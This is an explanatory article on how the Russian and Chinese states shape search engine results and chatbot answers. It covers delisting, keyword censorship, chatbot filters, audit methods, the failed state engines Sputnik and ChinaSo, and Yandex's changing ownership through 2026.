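# State influence over search engines and AI chatbots in Russia and China

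## How search engines and chatbots choose what people see, and where a state can step in

A search engine finds web pages that match a query and lists them in order, and a chatbot replies to questions in ordinary language. In Russia and China, domestic companies run the most popular services of both kinds. Yandex leads search in Russia. Baidu has been the best-known search engine in China for two decades, and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, now has the most users of any chatbot there. Both governments influence what such services show, partly through the companies' owners and the law, and partly through the newspapers and websites that supply the services with text.

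### One query through a search engine

When someone in Moscow types a query about a street protest, the search engine has already done much of the work. Programs called crawlers have followed links from page to page and copied billions of pages, and the engine has sorted the copies into an index. Like a book's index, it lists the pages that contain each word.

A government can act at this stage without touching the search engine. If it shuts down a news site or makes the editors afraid to cover the protest, the crawlers find nothing to copy. It can also order internet providers to block the site. In Russia, the media and communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, keeps the register of blocked sites. But blocking a site does not necessarily remove its pages from an index, especially when the crawler works from abroad. A user may still see a headline and two lines of text with a link that fails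 to open. Governments therefore also demand delisting, in which the search engine removes a page or site from its results while it stays online.

When a user enters a query, the engine pulls matching pages from its index and ranks them using many signals, such as how closely the words match, how many other sites link to the page, how recent it is, where the user is, and what earlier users clicked. Engineers once set most of the weights on these signals by hand. Now they train a model on pairs of pages that human raters or past clicks have put in order, adjusting it until the better page of each pair gets the higher score. A government could require the engine to favour licensed news outlets, or an owner could quietly ask for the same thing. This is probably the hardest intervention in search to prove, because a changed weight isn't visible on the results page.

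Filtering leaves traces, and search engines do it in two ways. *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China*, by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compares them. Google may delist individual pages or sites whose content is illegal where the user lives. The web search engines that the group tested in China instead apply rules to the query. If a query contains a certain keyword, the engine may return nothing, which Citizen Lab calls hard censorship. Or it may return only Chinese government sites and state-aligned media from a list of approved sites (an authorised-domain list), which Citizen Lab calls soft censorship. When pages are delisted one by one, a new article about a protest stays findable until somebody reports it, whereas a keyword rule also applies to articles published later.

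Autosuggestion lists possible completions as a user types, based mostly on what other people have searched for. A state's order to delete a completion is easy for the company to carry out, and few users will notice the change. Deleting a completion about a protest, for example, does little to stop people who already know about the protest from searching for it, but it keeps others from learning about it from the list.

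Most recently, search engines have begun to put a generated answer above the links. The engine passes the text of a few high-ranking pages to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the model writes a short reply from them. Every earlier intervention also affects this answer. If a filter has left only state-aligned media in the results, the answer will be a summary of state-aligned media. Readers are less likely to notice how narrow the list of sources was, and fewer of them scroll down to check. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a Chinese business report on Baidu's falling advertising income, attributes part of the fall to the answer at the top of the page, which takes clicks away from the paid links beneath it. Ordinary links presumably lose clicks as well.

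### One question through a chatbot

A chatbot answers the same question about the protest by a different process, but the result is much the same. Its language model first learns from a very large amount of text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a sentence. What it can later produce about the protest depends on how often the event appears in those texts and how they describe it. A government that shapes what a country's newspapers print can therefore shape part of the training text without contacting the developer, especially in a language that few people outside the country write.

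The developer then trains the model further on desired answers. People write sample replies or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model towards their choices. Yandex's *Alice, what's new?*, the release that introduced the chatbot Alice AI in October 2025, describes training on millions of everyday tasks drawn from search, assistants and other services. Most of this training concerns recipes and homework. But the same procedure can teach a model to decline a question or repeat official wording, and a state can demand this by making permission to operate depend on the answers. China does so by requiring developers to file models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content.

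Three more steps take place while the user waits. First, an input filter, which may be a keyword list or a small model, checks the question. If it flags the question, the user gets a canned reply and the main model never runs. Many chatbots then search the web and add the results to the question, so the blocks, delistings and approved lists that shape ordinary search also affect the chatbot's answer. Finally, an output filter checks the reply and may delete it after the first sentences have appeared on screen. Governments usually influence these steps through liability. A company that expects a fine for a forbidden answer but not for needless refusals has good reason to make its filters strict.

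In chatbots, hard censorship means a refusal, an error message or a canned denial in place of an answer. Soft censorship means an answer that leaves out or plays down key facts, which is much harder to spot.

A company can censor a chatbot with filters, which run on its servers, or through training, which sets the numbers in the model called parameters. When a developer releases open weights, meaning parameters that others can download and run, researchers can question the model without the company's filters, and any remaining slant must come from the training. According to the list in Yandex's *Press Releases*, the company open-sourced the language model behind its AI answers in search on 14 September 2026. Outsiders can therefore test that part of the Russian system, but not the choice of web pages that the model receives.

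### Four forms of control

A government needs some control over a company, or over the text the company relies on, before it can do any of this. The most obvious form is state ownership, in which the state founds or buys the service and appoints the people who run it. Both Russia and China have built search engines this way, but nobody has to use them.

Veto rights give a state power over a company it does not own. The best-known instrument is the golden share, whose veto rights go far beyond its economic value. A veto over the company's sale could affect search rankings only indirectly, because managers may avoid displeasing a state that can block their plans. Such influence is plausible but very difficult to measure.

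Legal duties apply to companies regardless of who owns them. A law or regulator specifies what a company must delist, filter or register, and sets a penalty for not complying. Bing is a clear example because it belongs to Microsoft, an American company, and Citizen Lab found that it applied the same type of keyword rules in China as its Chinese competitors. Yandex's description of itself as a private company in its financial reports is therefore little evidence that it is free from state influence.

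A state can also influence search results and chatbot answers by controlling the press, a method that is easily overlooked because it operates outside the search engine and the chatbot. Government bodies write or distribute news text that many outlets then publish under their own names. Such text can be called "state-coordinated media", whichever outlet prints it. If nine in ten articles about a protest carry the official version, a search engine that filters nothing and ranks articles even-handedly will still return mostly that version, and a language model trained on those articles will mostly learn it.

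A results page full of state media is compatible with all four forms of control, but further searches can narrow the possibilities. If a search for the exact title of an independent article about the protest brings it up, the engine has not delisted it. If the article still never appears for ordinary queries about the protest, the cause may be the ranking, or a keyword rule that the exact title doesn't trigger. Even then, the article may rank low simply because it has few links and readers, and this may be because the state has blocked the site, since blocking can also affect ranking.

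### How an audit works

In an audit, researchers send the same queries to several systems under controlled conditions and compare the answers. They fix a list of queries, some politically sensitive and some not, and send them at the same time from browsers with no search history. They then save the results and classify the sources, for instance as state-run, independent or foreign. For chatbots, they measure the refusal rate, the share of questions a model declines to answer, and check the remaining answers against a list of facts that a full answer would contain.

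An empty results page may mean that a search was censored or only that no page matches it. Citizen Lab told the two apart with queries it calls truisms. Many search services accept a symbol for "or", so a search for a suspect phrase *or* the word "the" must return something, because some page contains "the". If it returns nothing, the phrase has triggered a censorship rule. The group had to find a different construction for nearly every platform, but the method let it test long passages automatically and then isolate the part that triggered a rule. It found more than 60,000 rules on eight Chinese platforms.

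Audits of search engines and chatbots can mislead if they ignore the user's location and language. Seven of the eight platforms Citizen Lab studied censored results for everyone, but Bing did so only for users in mainland China, so a researcher who tested Bing only from Toronto would have missed the censorship. Language also affects results, though less deliberately. A Russian query draws on Russian pages, and a chatbot may answer differently in Russian and English because it learned from different texts in each.

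Random variation can also mislead auditors. Search engines constantly run experiments on their users and update their indexes, and chatbots pick their words partly by chance. A common measure of the similarity of two results pages is the number of addresses they share divided by the number of distinct addresses across both. If two engines each return ten addresses and share six, they score 6/14, or 0.43. But one engine given the same query twice might return lists that share only eight addresses, a score of 8/12, or 0.67, so only the gap between the two scores is evidence that the engines differ. Chatbots need repeated testing for the same reason. A model that refuses a question in 30% of runs will answer it five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so an auditor who asked five times might report no censorship.

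The third trap is the baseline. Auditors often compare Yandex or Baidu with Google, but Google is not a neutral standard. It has its own ranking, commercial interests and delistings, and its results in Moscow may also reflect Russian law. Two engines will also differ on harmless topics such as recipes and football, so a sounder design compares the gap between them on sensitive queries with the gap on harmless ones. If Yandex and Google differ as much on the weather as on the protest, the audit has found only ordinary differences between search engines, with no sign of politics. If they differ much more on the protest, something needs explaining, although the comparison cannot show which engine's results are unusual. Adding a third engine, or querying the same engine from another country, helps identify it.

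### Who uses what in 2026

Chinese users are moving from search to chatbots. The Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down from 708 million a year earlier, according to the newspaper 中国商报's report on the company's results, *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). These figures count users rather than queries, so they don't measure Baidu's share of search. Doubao was the most used dedicated AI app that month, with 419 million monthly users, ahead of three other Chinese apps, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao, according to QuestMobile figures cited by 快马财媒. Search results also now include AI-generated content, which appeared on about 70% of Baidu's mobile results pages in October 2025, according to Baidu (2025).

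Yandex still leads search in Russia. Its *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за I квартал 2026 года* (2026) puts the company's share of Russian search at 69.8% in the first quarter of 2026, as measured by its own counter, Yandex Radar. The head of its search business said Google had nearly all the rest, www1.ru (2026) reported in April. The company also claimed then that in no other country does a local engine beat Google under free user choice. That choice is somewhat constrained, however. Kommersant's *Серфинг приводят в соответствие* (2026) found that the monthly audience of Yandex's main app grew by 31% in the year to August, while Chrome's fell by 3% and Opera's by 19%. The newspaper attributes this to a number of Russian sites, including banks, losing their security certificates, which browsers check before opening a site without a warning.

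In the third quarter of 2026, Yandex's Alice AI answered 44% of queries on its search engine, and 54.8 million people a month used those answers, up from 48.3 million in the first quarter. The third-quarter figures come from Sostav's *Оборот «Яндекса» от услуг по рекламе и продвижению вырос на 10%* (2026), a trade-press summary of the company's results. The 44% is not comparable with Baidu's 70%, which is the share of mobile pages with any generated content. Weekly users of the separate Alice AI chat rose from 24 million to 45 million over the same months.

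A count from outside Yandex, by the analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline, found that 67% of Russian users of AI services used Yandex's Alice AI in the first quarter, 29% used DeepSeek and 7% used ChatGPT, with some people using more than one, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). Beeline also estimated that one Russian in nine, or roughly 16 million people, used AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 24 million weekly users that Yandex claimed for Alice AI alone in that quarter. The ranking is probably more reliable than the totals. It puts DeepSeek, which its Chinese developer trained under Chinese rules, second in Russia.

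## Search engines built by the state: Sputnik in Russia and ChinaSo in China

Russia tried outright state ownership of a search engine with Sputnik, which launched in 2014. China tried it with Jike and Panguso, and then with ChinaSo, which replaced both. Hardly anyone used any of them, although their backers had public money and plenty of publicity.

### Sputnik

The idea of a Russian state search engine goes back to the war with Georgia in August 2008, when critical reports about the war appeared high in search results, according to The Moscow Times (2013). *Turning the Virtual Tables* (Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker, 2016), a study of Russian internet policy, recounts that Dmitry Medvedev, then president, mentioned a national search engine soon afterwards. An early version of the plan promised access to "safe information" and a filter against sites with banned content, according to the free-speech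 organisation Index on Censorship, which cited a Russian newspaper. The same report mentioned Google's growth as a possible second motive. Google then held only 22% of the Russian market, but its share was rising fast.

Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, was chosen to build Sputnik, and by then the project's public aims sounded milder. The Calvert Journal reported that Rostelecom presented Sputnik as a way for families to find a particular medicine or enrol a child in kindergarten. A source at the company denied that it would filter results. Yet Davies (2017), drawing on the business daily Vedomosti, reports in *Kremlin Search Engine Sputnik Could Close Amid Massive Losses* that the engine put government sources first and was supposed to give state media the reach of the big news aggregators.

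Rostelecom launched a trial version of Sputnik on 22 May 2014. The company's vice president put the development cost at less than $42 million, while Vedomosti later gave an initial cost of about $20 million. Sputnik handled 141,800 searches on the first day and 16,500 a week later. That was 0.01% of the market, against 62% for Yandex and 28% for Google.

These counts come from Bodner (2014), in *Test*. Bodner also ran a small audit for The Moscow Times, typing the same Russian queries into Sputnik, Yandex and Google while logged out and with the browser's cache cleared. Sputnik's menu still described Crimea as part of Ukraine, two months after Russia annexed it. Sputnik's first result for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was his blog, although the authorities had blocked it. For Right Sector, a Ukrainian paramilitary group then prominent in Russian state media, Sputnik found nothing newer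 than April. It also missed a Reuters investigation into officials close to President Putin, which was the top result on Yandex and Google.

Bodner concluded that Sputnik was inept rather than censored, because a filtering engine would have pushed pro-government articles up the page. But a filter can also remove pages, which could explain the missing Reuters report. Navalny's blog is better evidence for Bodner's conclusion, since no competent censor would have left it in first place. The test covered only a handful of queries in the engine's second week, so it can't rule out the later preference for government sources that Vedomosti described.

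Sputnik lost 150.5 million roubles in 2014 on revenues of 136.6 million, and in April 2016 it sent only 100,823 users to other sites, Davies reports. By May 2017 people close to the company expected it to close or switch to data analysis, for which it already had government contracts. In December 2017, however, Rostelecom planned to invest another 260.4 million roubles in the search engine and its browser, according to Telecompaper's *Rostelecom continues investing in Sputnik search engine* (2017). The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in September 2020 that the search engine had stopped working, in an article listed among the references of Wikipedia's *Sputnik (search engine)*.

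### Jike, Panguso and ChinaSo

China's first state search engine appeared in the summer of 2010, a few months after Google stopped censoring its Chinese results and moved the service to Hong Kong. People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, launched it as Goso and renamed it Jike in 2011. Jiang (2012), in *Internet Companies in China*, describes the launch as part of Beijing's response to Google, in which the government also claimed "internet sovereignty" over Chinese territory. Independence from foreign firms was thus a motive from the start, as it was in Russia.

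Jike's managing director was Deng Yaping, a table tennis player with four Olympic gold medals. She described the aim as "not to make money but to fulfill national duties". The engine carried no advertising and relied on state funds. Its chief scientist came from Google's Chinese research institute, and by June 2011 the company employed about 100 people. The Next Web reported in *China launches state-run search engine, gains support from Internet bigs* (2011) that Baidu's chief scientist attended the official launch as a supporter. Baidu may not have felt threatened, or it may have thought that staying away would be unwise.

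Meanwhile Xinhua, the state news agency, had launched a rival search engine, Panguso, in 2011 with China Mobile, the largest mobile operator. Two arms of the state were now competing for users, though neither had many.

Estimates of the two engines' popularity differ by a factor of thousands, but all are tiny. TechNewsWorld's *China Risks Another State-Run Search Engine Faceplant* gives 0.4% as the most that either is thought to have reached, and VCPost's *China launches new government-run search site again* (2014) gives less than 0.2%. In February 2013 Quartz put Jike below 0.0001%, or one search in a million. That figure is probably too low, because Alexa, which ranked websites by traffic, listed Jike as the 376th most visited site in China a few months later.

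Jike's cost is just as uncertain. An anonymous insider told a Chinese technology blog that Jike had spent 2 billion yuan, about $320 million, which would be more than seven times the highest figure for Sputnik. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, then asked on his microblog, which had 30 million followers, why the Party was spending taxpayers' money on a search engine and choosing its boss. Two social media companies barred Lee from posting for three days, and the authorities told the blog to remove its article. Jike replied through another state newspaper that it was hiring and that its priority was technology rather than profit.

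By that summer the authorities were pressing Panguso and Jike to merge and hoping to keep the matter quiet, according to a source in *Search engines Panguso, Jike 'plan to merge'* (Shen, 2013). The source also expected China Mobile to pull out because of the losses. From 1 November Jike redirected web searches to Panguso. *State-backed search engines reportedly merge* (Zhang, 2014) reports that the merged engine, ChinaSo, began trial operation on 1 March 2014, with Xinhua and People's Daily as joint managers.

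ChinaSo called itself an "authoritative national search" and put approved sources first. Communication scholars Min Jiang and Kristen Okamoto tested it for the University of Sydney's *Will China's new national search engine, ChinaSo, fare better*. A search for "New York Times" returned no link to the newspaper's site, which China blocks. The first page offered Chinese encyclopedia entries, the company's share price, and stories about the paper from official outlets such as People's Daily's website and Global Times. These results suggest that ChinaSo used a list of authorised domains, but a single query can't rule out that its index simply contained few other sites. The search box also listed "top search topics", many of them about the central government's anti-corruption campaign. Jiang and Okamoto suspected that editors, rather than users, had chosen these.

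ChinaSo did a little better than Jike and rose to 225th place among websites in China by February 2015, when Baidu was first. In July 2016 The World of Chinese (2016) described ChinaSo as a platform that seven news organisations ran under the Party's Propaganda Department, and noted that 42,000 people had searched for ChinaSo on Baidu in one day.

How much use ChinaSo gets in 2026 is unclear, but the state media behind it have moved on to newer products. On 26 June 2026 Xinhua released 新华语典 (Xinhua Yudian), an AI service for political news that answers questions, compiles daily briefings, checks whether a document uses the official wording, and drafts texts in an institution's house style. Xinhua Daily Telegraph (2026), the agency's newspaper, says that the service draws on a collection of several hundred billion characters and promises that "mainstream values" will steer it. Like ChinaSo,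 it puts approved sources first, but with a chatbot instead of a list of links.

### Why so few people used them

Jiang and Okamoto blame Jike's failure on inferior technology, poor management, financial trouble and indifferent users. Financial trouble is the least convincing cause if the 2 billion yuan figure is roughly right. Inferior technology and user indifference mattered more, and each made the other worse.

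Search engines train their ranking partly on past clicks, and a new engine has none. In Sputnik's first week, Yandex had a share of 62% against Sputnik's 0.01%, so it handled about 6,200 searches for every one on Sputnik. This disadvantage is greatest for unusual questions. Suppose that one search in a million concerns a certain rare medicine. Yandex would receive about a hundred such searches a day and could soon learn which page satisfied people, while Sputnik would receive one every two months. Worse results then drive users away, leaving the engine with fewer clicks to improve its ranking.

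Nobody has measured how much of Sputnik's weakness came from its lack of users. Bodner found that the engine returned no news after April, which means it wasn't crawling often enough, and money and engineers can fix that without any users. The test's search for a pharmacy brought up one in Novosibirsk, 3,400 kilometres from Moscow, which is closer to the kind of mistake that users' clicks correct. Before the launch, Vladimir Gabriyelyan, technical director of the Russian rival Mail.ru, had said that Rostelecom had no experience with internet projects and that a search engine was very hard to promote.

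A default setting can make up for a lot of this, because many people never change the search engine that comes with their browser. *State-Run Search Engine to Launch in Spring* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reported that Rostelecom planned to make Sputnik the default in state companies and government departments, at a time when the state employed about a quarter of working Russians. A spokeswoman for Medvedev, by then prime minister, had already said that using it would be optional. In April 2016, Sputnik sent 100,823 users to other sites, or about 3,400 a day, out of a state workforce of many millions. Either few offices ever set the default, or their staff went around it. In China, China Mobile could have done the most to establish a default, but it reportedly wanted to leave.

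The more basic problem was that people had no reason to switch. This is clearer in China, where the incumbent, Baidu, had a real weakness. It sold places in its results and marked them poorly, and state television had attacked it for this in 2008 and 2011. Jiang thought that an engine without advertisements might benefit. Many people's search habits had also just been disrupted, but Baidu gained almost all the share that Google lost around its move to Hong Kong. Google's share of Chinese search fell from about 35% to 18.9%, while Baidu's rose from about 60% to 75.9%.

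State engines also could not compete on content. Jike did not show forbidden material, and Baidu, which also filters, already offered what was permitted. Jiang and Okamoto report that some users found ChinaSo better than the commercial engines for official policies and statements. That is useful, but it is a small part of what people search for, and it gives them little reason to return for everyday searches such as recipes.

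Russia had even less of a gap in its search market. Yandex was already a Russian engine, and it had beaten Google without government protection, as Sanovich and colleagues point out. They also mention a Turkish project that began in 2009 and still had not launched in late 2014.

### Did failure change the policy?

The dates do not support the idea that both governments decided to work through popular private search engines only after their own engines had failed.

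The Chinese state had control over private search engines before it built its own. Google, which censored its results in China from 2006, drew up its blocking list by testing what Baidu and other competitors already blocked. After the state's search engine Jike failed, the state responded with ChinaSo, which Jiang and Okamoto took as a sign that it had not given up. Xinhua's AI service of June 2026 also suggests this.

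There is some evidence on the other side. In October 2026 Xinhua's website began selling a service that helps companies appear in the answers of other firms' chatbots. Xinhua promises that those answers will describe the client more accurately and favourably. Companies need the service, according to Xinhua's *新华网AI搜* (2026), because people now take the chatbot's answer and skip the links, so they do not see brands that the chatbot treats as unreliable. A state news agency therefore accepts that the audience uses other companies' platforms. But the service is a marketing product for businesses, and Xinhua still runs its own chatbot.

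For Russia, Sanovich and colleagues come closest to supporting the idea that Sputnik's failure taught the state to control popular platforms instead. They write that the loyalty of some existing platforms, and hostile takeovers of others, removed the need to build new ones. However, they cite no government decision to that effect, and they were writing in 2016, when Sputnik was still running. They also reverse the cause and effect, arguing that control over popular platforms made Sputnik superfluous.

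Russian officials also don't seem to have concluded from Sputnik that state substitutes for popular sites don't work. Rostelecom put new money into Sputnik seven months after the first reports of its closure. In 2019 Putin suggested the Great Russian Encyclopedia, a state-funded reference work, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Its editors announced its closure in 2024 after the government stopped funding it, according to Meduza's *The death of the 'Wikipedia killer'* (2024).

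Both governments could probably tolerate the failure of their own search engines because they had other ways to influence the popular ones. In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sberbank had received a golden share in Yandex in 2009, five years before Sputnik's launch.

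## Who owns Yandex: from the 2009 golden share to 2026

In 2008 the Kremlin was worried about who owned Yandex and what its news service showed. The company was then preparing to sell shares on an American exchange, according to Mironenko's *Yandex*, a history of the company for the independent Russian outlet The Bell. It already had Western money from the investment firm Baring Vostok, which had bought 35.7% in 2000. Officials told the founders privately that Yandex was strategically important but had the "wrong" shareholders. That summer Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire friendly to the Kremlin, tried to buy a large stake, and the shareholders refused.

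Online coverage of the war with Georgia that August angered the presidential administration, and Vladislav Surkov, one of its most powerful officials, went to Yandex's headquarters with a list of questions about how the news service worked. Arkady Volozh, the co-founder who ran Yandex, asked Alexander Voloshin, a former head of the administration, to mediate.

### The golden share of 2009

The compromise took effect on 23 September 2009, when Yandex's Dutch parent company, Yandex N.V., sold Sberbank a single special share for €1. Under its terms (Yandex, 2009), Sberbank could veto any attempt by one investor, or a group of related investors, to accumulate more than 25% of the company. Sberbank got no board seat, no say in operating decisions and no financial interest, and it could not transfer the share without the board's approval.

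Yandex had its own reasons to want this. The government was discussing a national search engine and the purchase of stakes of up to 10% in all strategic companies, according to The Bell's *State-owned Sberbank in bid to take controlling stake in Yandex*, and Usmanov was still a possible buyer. Giving a state bank a veto dealt with all three threats while conceding little. Yandex chose the holder itself through a tender among several state companies, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Sells Golden Share to Sberbank* reported at the time.

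Yandex went ahead with its American share sale in 2011, warning investors in the prospectus that it was "particularly vulnerable to politically motivated actions". In 2014 Herman Gref, the head of state-controlled Sberbank, joined the board. The golden share did not entitle him to a seat. The Moscow Times reported that Yandex had invited him because it wanted help with lobbying as internet regulation grew.

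### The Public Interest Foundation of 2019

In 2018 Sberbank, which was building a technology business, proposed to buy up to 30% of Yandex. The following year a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, introduced a bill to keep foreign holdings in Russian internet companies below 50%. About 85% of Yandex N.V.'s shares traded on Nasdaq, so the bill threatened the company's whole structure.

In response, Yandex proposed on 18 November 2019 to transfer the golden share to a Public Interest Foundation run by a board of 11 Russian citizens. Gorelkin withdrew the bill the same day, according to the news report *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. Sberbank agreed to give up its golden share for €1, the price it had paid.

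The foundation's powers were much broader than Sberbank's. It could block anyone from accumulating more than 10% of the votes, and it could nominate two directors. The Bell's *Yandex* also lists vetoes over major transactions, deals said to threaten national security and deals involving Russian users' personal data. The last two came closer to control over how the company was run than any power Sberbank had, since "national security" can be interpreted broadly. But they were only vetoes, and the foundation could not appoint a majority of the board, dismiss an engineer or tell the search team which pages to rank higher.

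It was less clear who would direct the 11 citizens. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied that the government had been involved. A source close to the Kremlin told the news agency Interfax that nobody makes such decisions without coordinating with the presidential administration. Peskov's denial is hard to reconcile with Volozh's statement that Yandex had discussed the plan with the Kremlin and received "broad support".

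### Sanctions, departures and the 2024 sale

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended this arrangement. Many employees left Russia, Yandex sold its news service and home page to the internet company VK, and the EU sanctioned Yandex's founder, Volozh. Marin (2023), in *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex*, reports that Volozh had resigned from every post by December 2022, but his family trust still held 45.1% of the votes. Volozh, who was based abroad and no longer ran the company, could therefore still block its sale.

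Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, left the government's audit body to join Yandex as an adviser and worked on a plan to sell the Russian business to about 20 billionaires. Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, objected and proposed external management, which in Marin's view amounted to nationalisation. Kostin's proposal found no support, partly because it might have driven away the engineers. In August 2023 Volozh, the founder, called the invasion "barbaric". According to Marin, the remark cut his expected payment from $250 million to $70–80 million.

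At this stage the state's main power over Yandex lay outside the company's charter. A presidential decree set a special procedure for foreigners selling shares in Russian companies, and both a government commission and the foundation had to approve the restructuring. The government also required foreign owners who left to sell at a discount of at least 50%. None of these bodies could formally compel Yandex N.V. to sell, but they could decide whether it could sell, to whom, and at roughly what loss.

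The price was 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion), against a "fair value" that Yandex N.V. put at 918 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Strikes $5.2Bln Deal With Russian Investors* (2024). That is a 48% discount, slightly less than the compulsory minimum, so the government presumably used another valuation. Either way, the compulsory discount transferred roughly half the value of the business from its old shareholders, most of them foreign, to the new Russian ones.

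The buyer was a closed investment fund called Consortium.First. A fund of Yandex managers held 35%, the venture investor Alexander Chachava 25%, a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil 15%, the financier Pavel Prass 15%, and Alexander Ryazanov, a former manager at Gazprom, 10%. The sale closed in July 2024. Yandex N.V. kept some international businesses and became Nebius, which Volozh was due to run. By July 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia owned 9.3% of Nebius, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

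The Public Interest Foundation kept a golden share in the new Russian parent company, and a fund representing the managers received a special share, Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex* reported. The managers can veto certain matters on the board and at shareholders' meetings. According to Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026), the holder of one special share, presumably the foundation, appoints two of the ten directors, and the holder of another, presumably the managers' fund, appoints two more. Ordinary shareholders elect the other six, so the foundation's directors cannot carry a vote by themselves.

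### Who holds the shares now

The buyers had promised not to sell for a year. On 26 May 2025, days after the year ended, Ryazanov's part of the consortium passed to Catalytic People, according to Interfax's *T-Technologies, Interros entity now owns member of consortium that bought Yandex* (2025). T-Technologies, a Russian banking group, had recently acquired control of Catalytic People, which is also linked to Interros, billionaire Vladimir Potanin's holding company.

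The billionaire Potanin had been one of the lead negotiators in the 2024 sale but could not openly take part because he was under sanctions, according to The Bell's *Yandex gets a new set of owners*, published that February. Two of The Bell's sources believed that some of the named buyers were standing in for others. Ryazanov's exit is consistent with that suspicion, but he may simply have sold at a profit once the lock-up ended.

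In July 2025 the fund handed its shares to its members, and Yandex published the result:

| Holder | Share of capital |
|---|---|
| Yandex managers | 16.3% |
| Chachava | 16.03% |
| Catalytic People | 9.89% |
| Other large shareholders, not named | 24.36% |
| Administrators of the staff share scheme | 3.62% |
| Traded on the exchange | 29.8% |

The unnamed holders make up the difference between the 66.58% that Yandex attributed to "major shareholders" and the three stakes it listed. The managers' stake is smaller than expected. The fund held 64.58% of Yandex at the end of 2024, so the managers' 35% of the fund should have been worth about 22.6% of the company, while Ryazanov's tenth should have given Catalytic People about 6.5%. Either the managers had given up shares in the meantime or their original part was smaller. CNews, a Russian technology news site, puts that part at 25%, which would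 match the published figure almost exactly.

Ordinary shareholders can vote on six directors but have no veto. The same limits apply to the 6.8% of votes that Alexander Kalin, a former head of the brokerage Alor, held from August 2025. Kalin gave up the stake on 11 November 2026, Kommersant reported two weeks later. CNews published more about the buyers, Olga Bulantseva and Andrei Mordavchenkov, on 1 December. Each buyer owns 26% of a company that owns half of a second company. The second company owns nearly all of a third, which owns the two asset managers that hold the Yandex shares. On Kommersant's figures, each buyer's own interest in Yandex is less than 1% (0.26 × 0.5 × 6.51% of the capital). The owners behind the rest of the chain are not publicly known.

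Chachava, the largest individual shareholder, left the board in November 2026 after the EU sanctioned him. According to CNews, the EU cited the substantial revenue Yandex brings the Russian government and the large stake Chachava's other company holds in the online retailer Ozon. Yandex said the sanctions did not apply to the company.

### Stopping a foreign buyer in 2010, 2020 and 2025

Suppose that a foreign company wanted 30% of Yandex.

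In 2010 Sberbank could have vetoed the purchase of a 30% stake, because its threshold was 25%. More simply, Yandex's existing owners could have refused to sell, since the shares did not yet trade on any exchange. Even a successful buyer would have gained little control, because ten-vote shares became one-vote shares when they changed hands. Yandex had about 270 million ten-vote shares and 30 million one-vote shares, so a buyer of 90 million ten-vote shares would have held 90 million of 1.92 billion votes, or 4.7%.

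In 2020 the buyer could have bought shares on Nasdaq. The foundation could have intervened once the buyer held more than 10% of the votes. Because the shares on the exchange carried only one vote each, the buyer might by then have owned considerably more than 10% of the company. Mironenko describes the threshold as 10% of Yandex rather than of its votes, which would have let the foundation intervene earlier. Volozh's trust, with close to half the votes, could have kept the buyer from taking control but not from buying shares.

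By 2025 all the shares traded on the exchange added up to 29.8%, just short of the target, so the buyer would also have needed shares from a member of the consortium or from the staff scheme, sellers whom the Kremlin had accepted a year earlier. The foundation could presumably still have vetoed the stake if its 2019 threshold survived the move to the Russian company, and the managers' veto might also have covered it. In 2010 one state bank had held the only special veto. A Western buyer would also have had to consider sanctions at home.

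### The October 2026 outages

All these vetoes concern who owns Yandex, and they did not protect its data centres from attack. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that Ukrainian drones hit data centres in Sasovo on the night of 7 October 2026, in Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir that weekend. These were three of the company's six sites, and two of them shut down completely. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

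After the first strike, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal. Taxis, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming all suffered, as did government agencies, private firms and news sites that rent Yandex's infrastructure. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that an industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to six months, and that Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for the year on 29 October, saying it had restored "key features" but not everything.

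That newspaper's list of disrupted services does not include search. If search had failed, the only large alternative would have been Google. The Sasovo site also reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. The government's dependence on Yandex gives the state a strong reason to keep the company in friendly hands, but it also gives Yandex's managers some bargaining power, because punishing the company would disrupt the government's own services.

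### An arm of the state, or a private company?

The main argument for calling Yandex an arm of the state is how its present owners acquired their shares. Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, oversaw the search for buyers, according to Mironenko. Prass had worked with companies controlled by Yuri Kovalchuk, a sanctioned banker and friend of Putin, and Chachava had invested in start-ups alongside Kiriyenko's son, who heads VK. The Bell concluded that the named buyers were "just a front". Its evidence, which consists of anonymous sources and business connections, does not prove this, but the chains of companies behind the 6.8% stake show how easily a front could exist.

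On the other side, the state has no known majority, the foundation can block decisions but not impose them, and the Kremlin passed up a chance to nationalise the company. Yandex points out that no shareholder has control and that seven of its nine directors at the end of 2025 were independent. The number of independent directors is weak evidence, because it rose from five a year earlier without any new appointments. Two sitting directors stopped counting as affiliated once the consortium's fund had distributed its shares.

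The best evidence that Yandex's obedience did not depend on Russian ownership is that it came before the company became Russian-owned in 2024. Yandex gave up its news service in 2022 and, as Marin recounts, removed links to banned sites and independent media from its search results after the invasion. At that time its parent was still Dutch and a large part of its capital was foreign. Law, blocking orders and the personal risk to managers in Moscow were apparently enough to make it comply.

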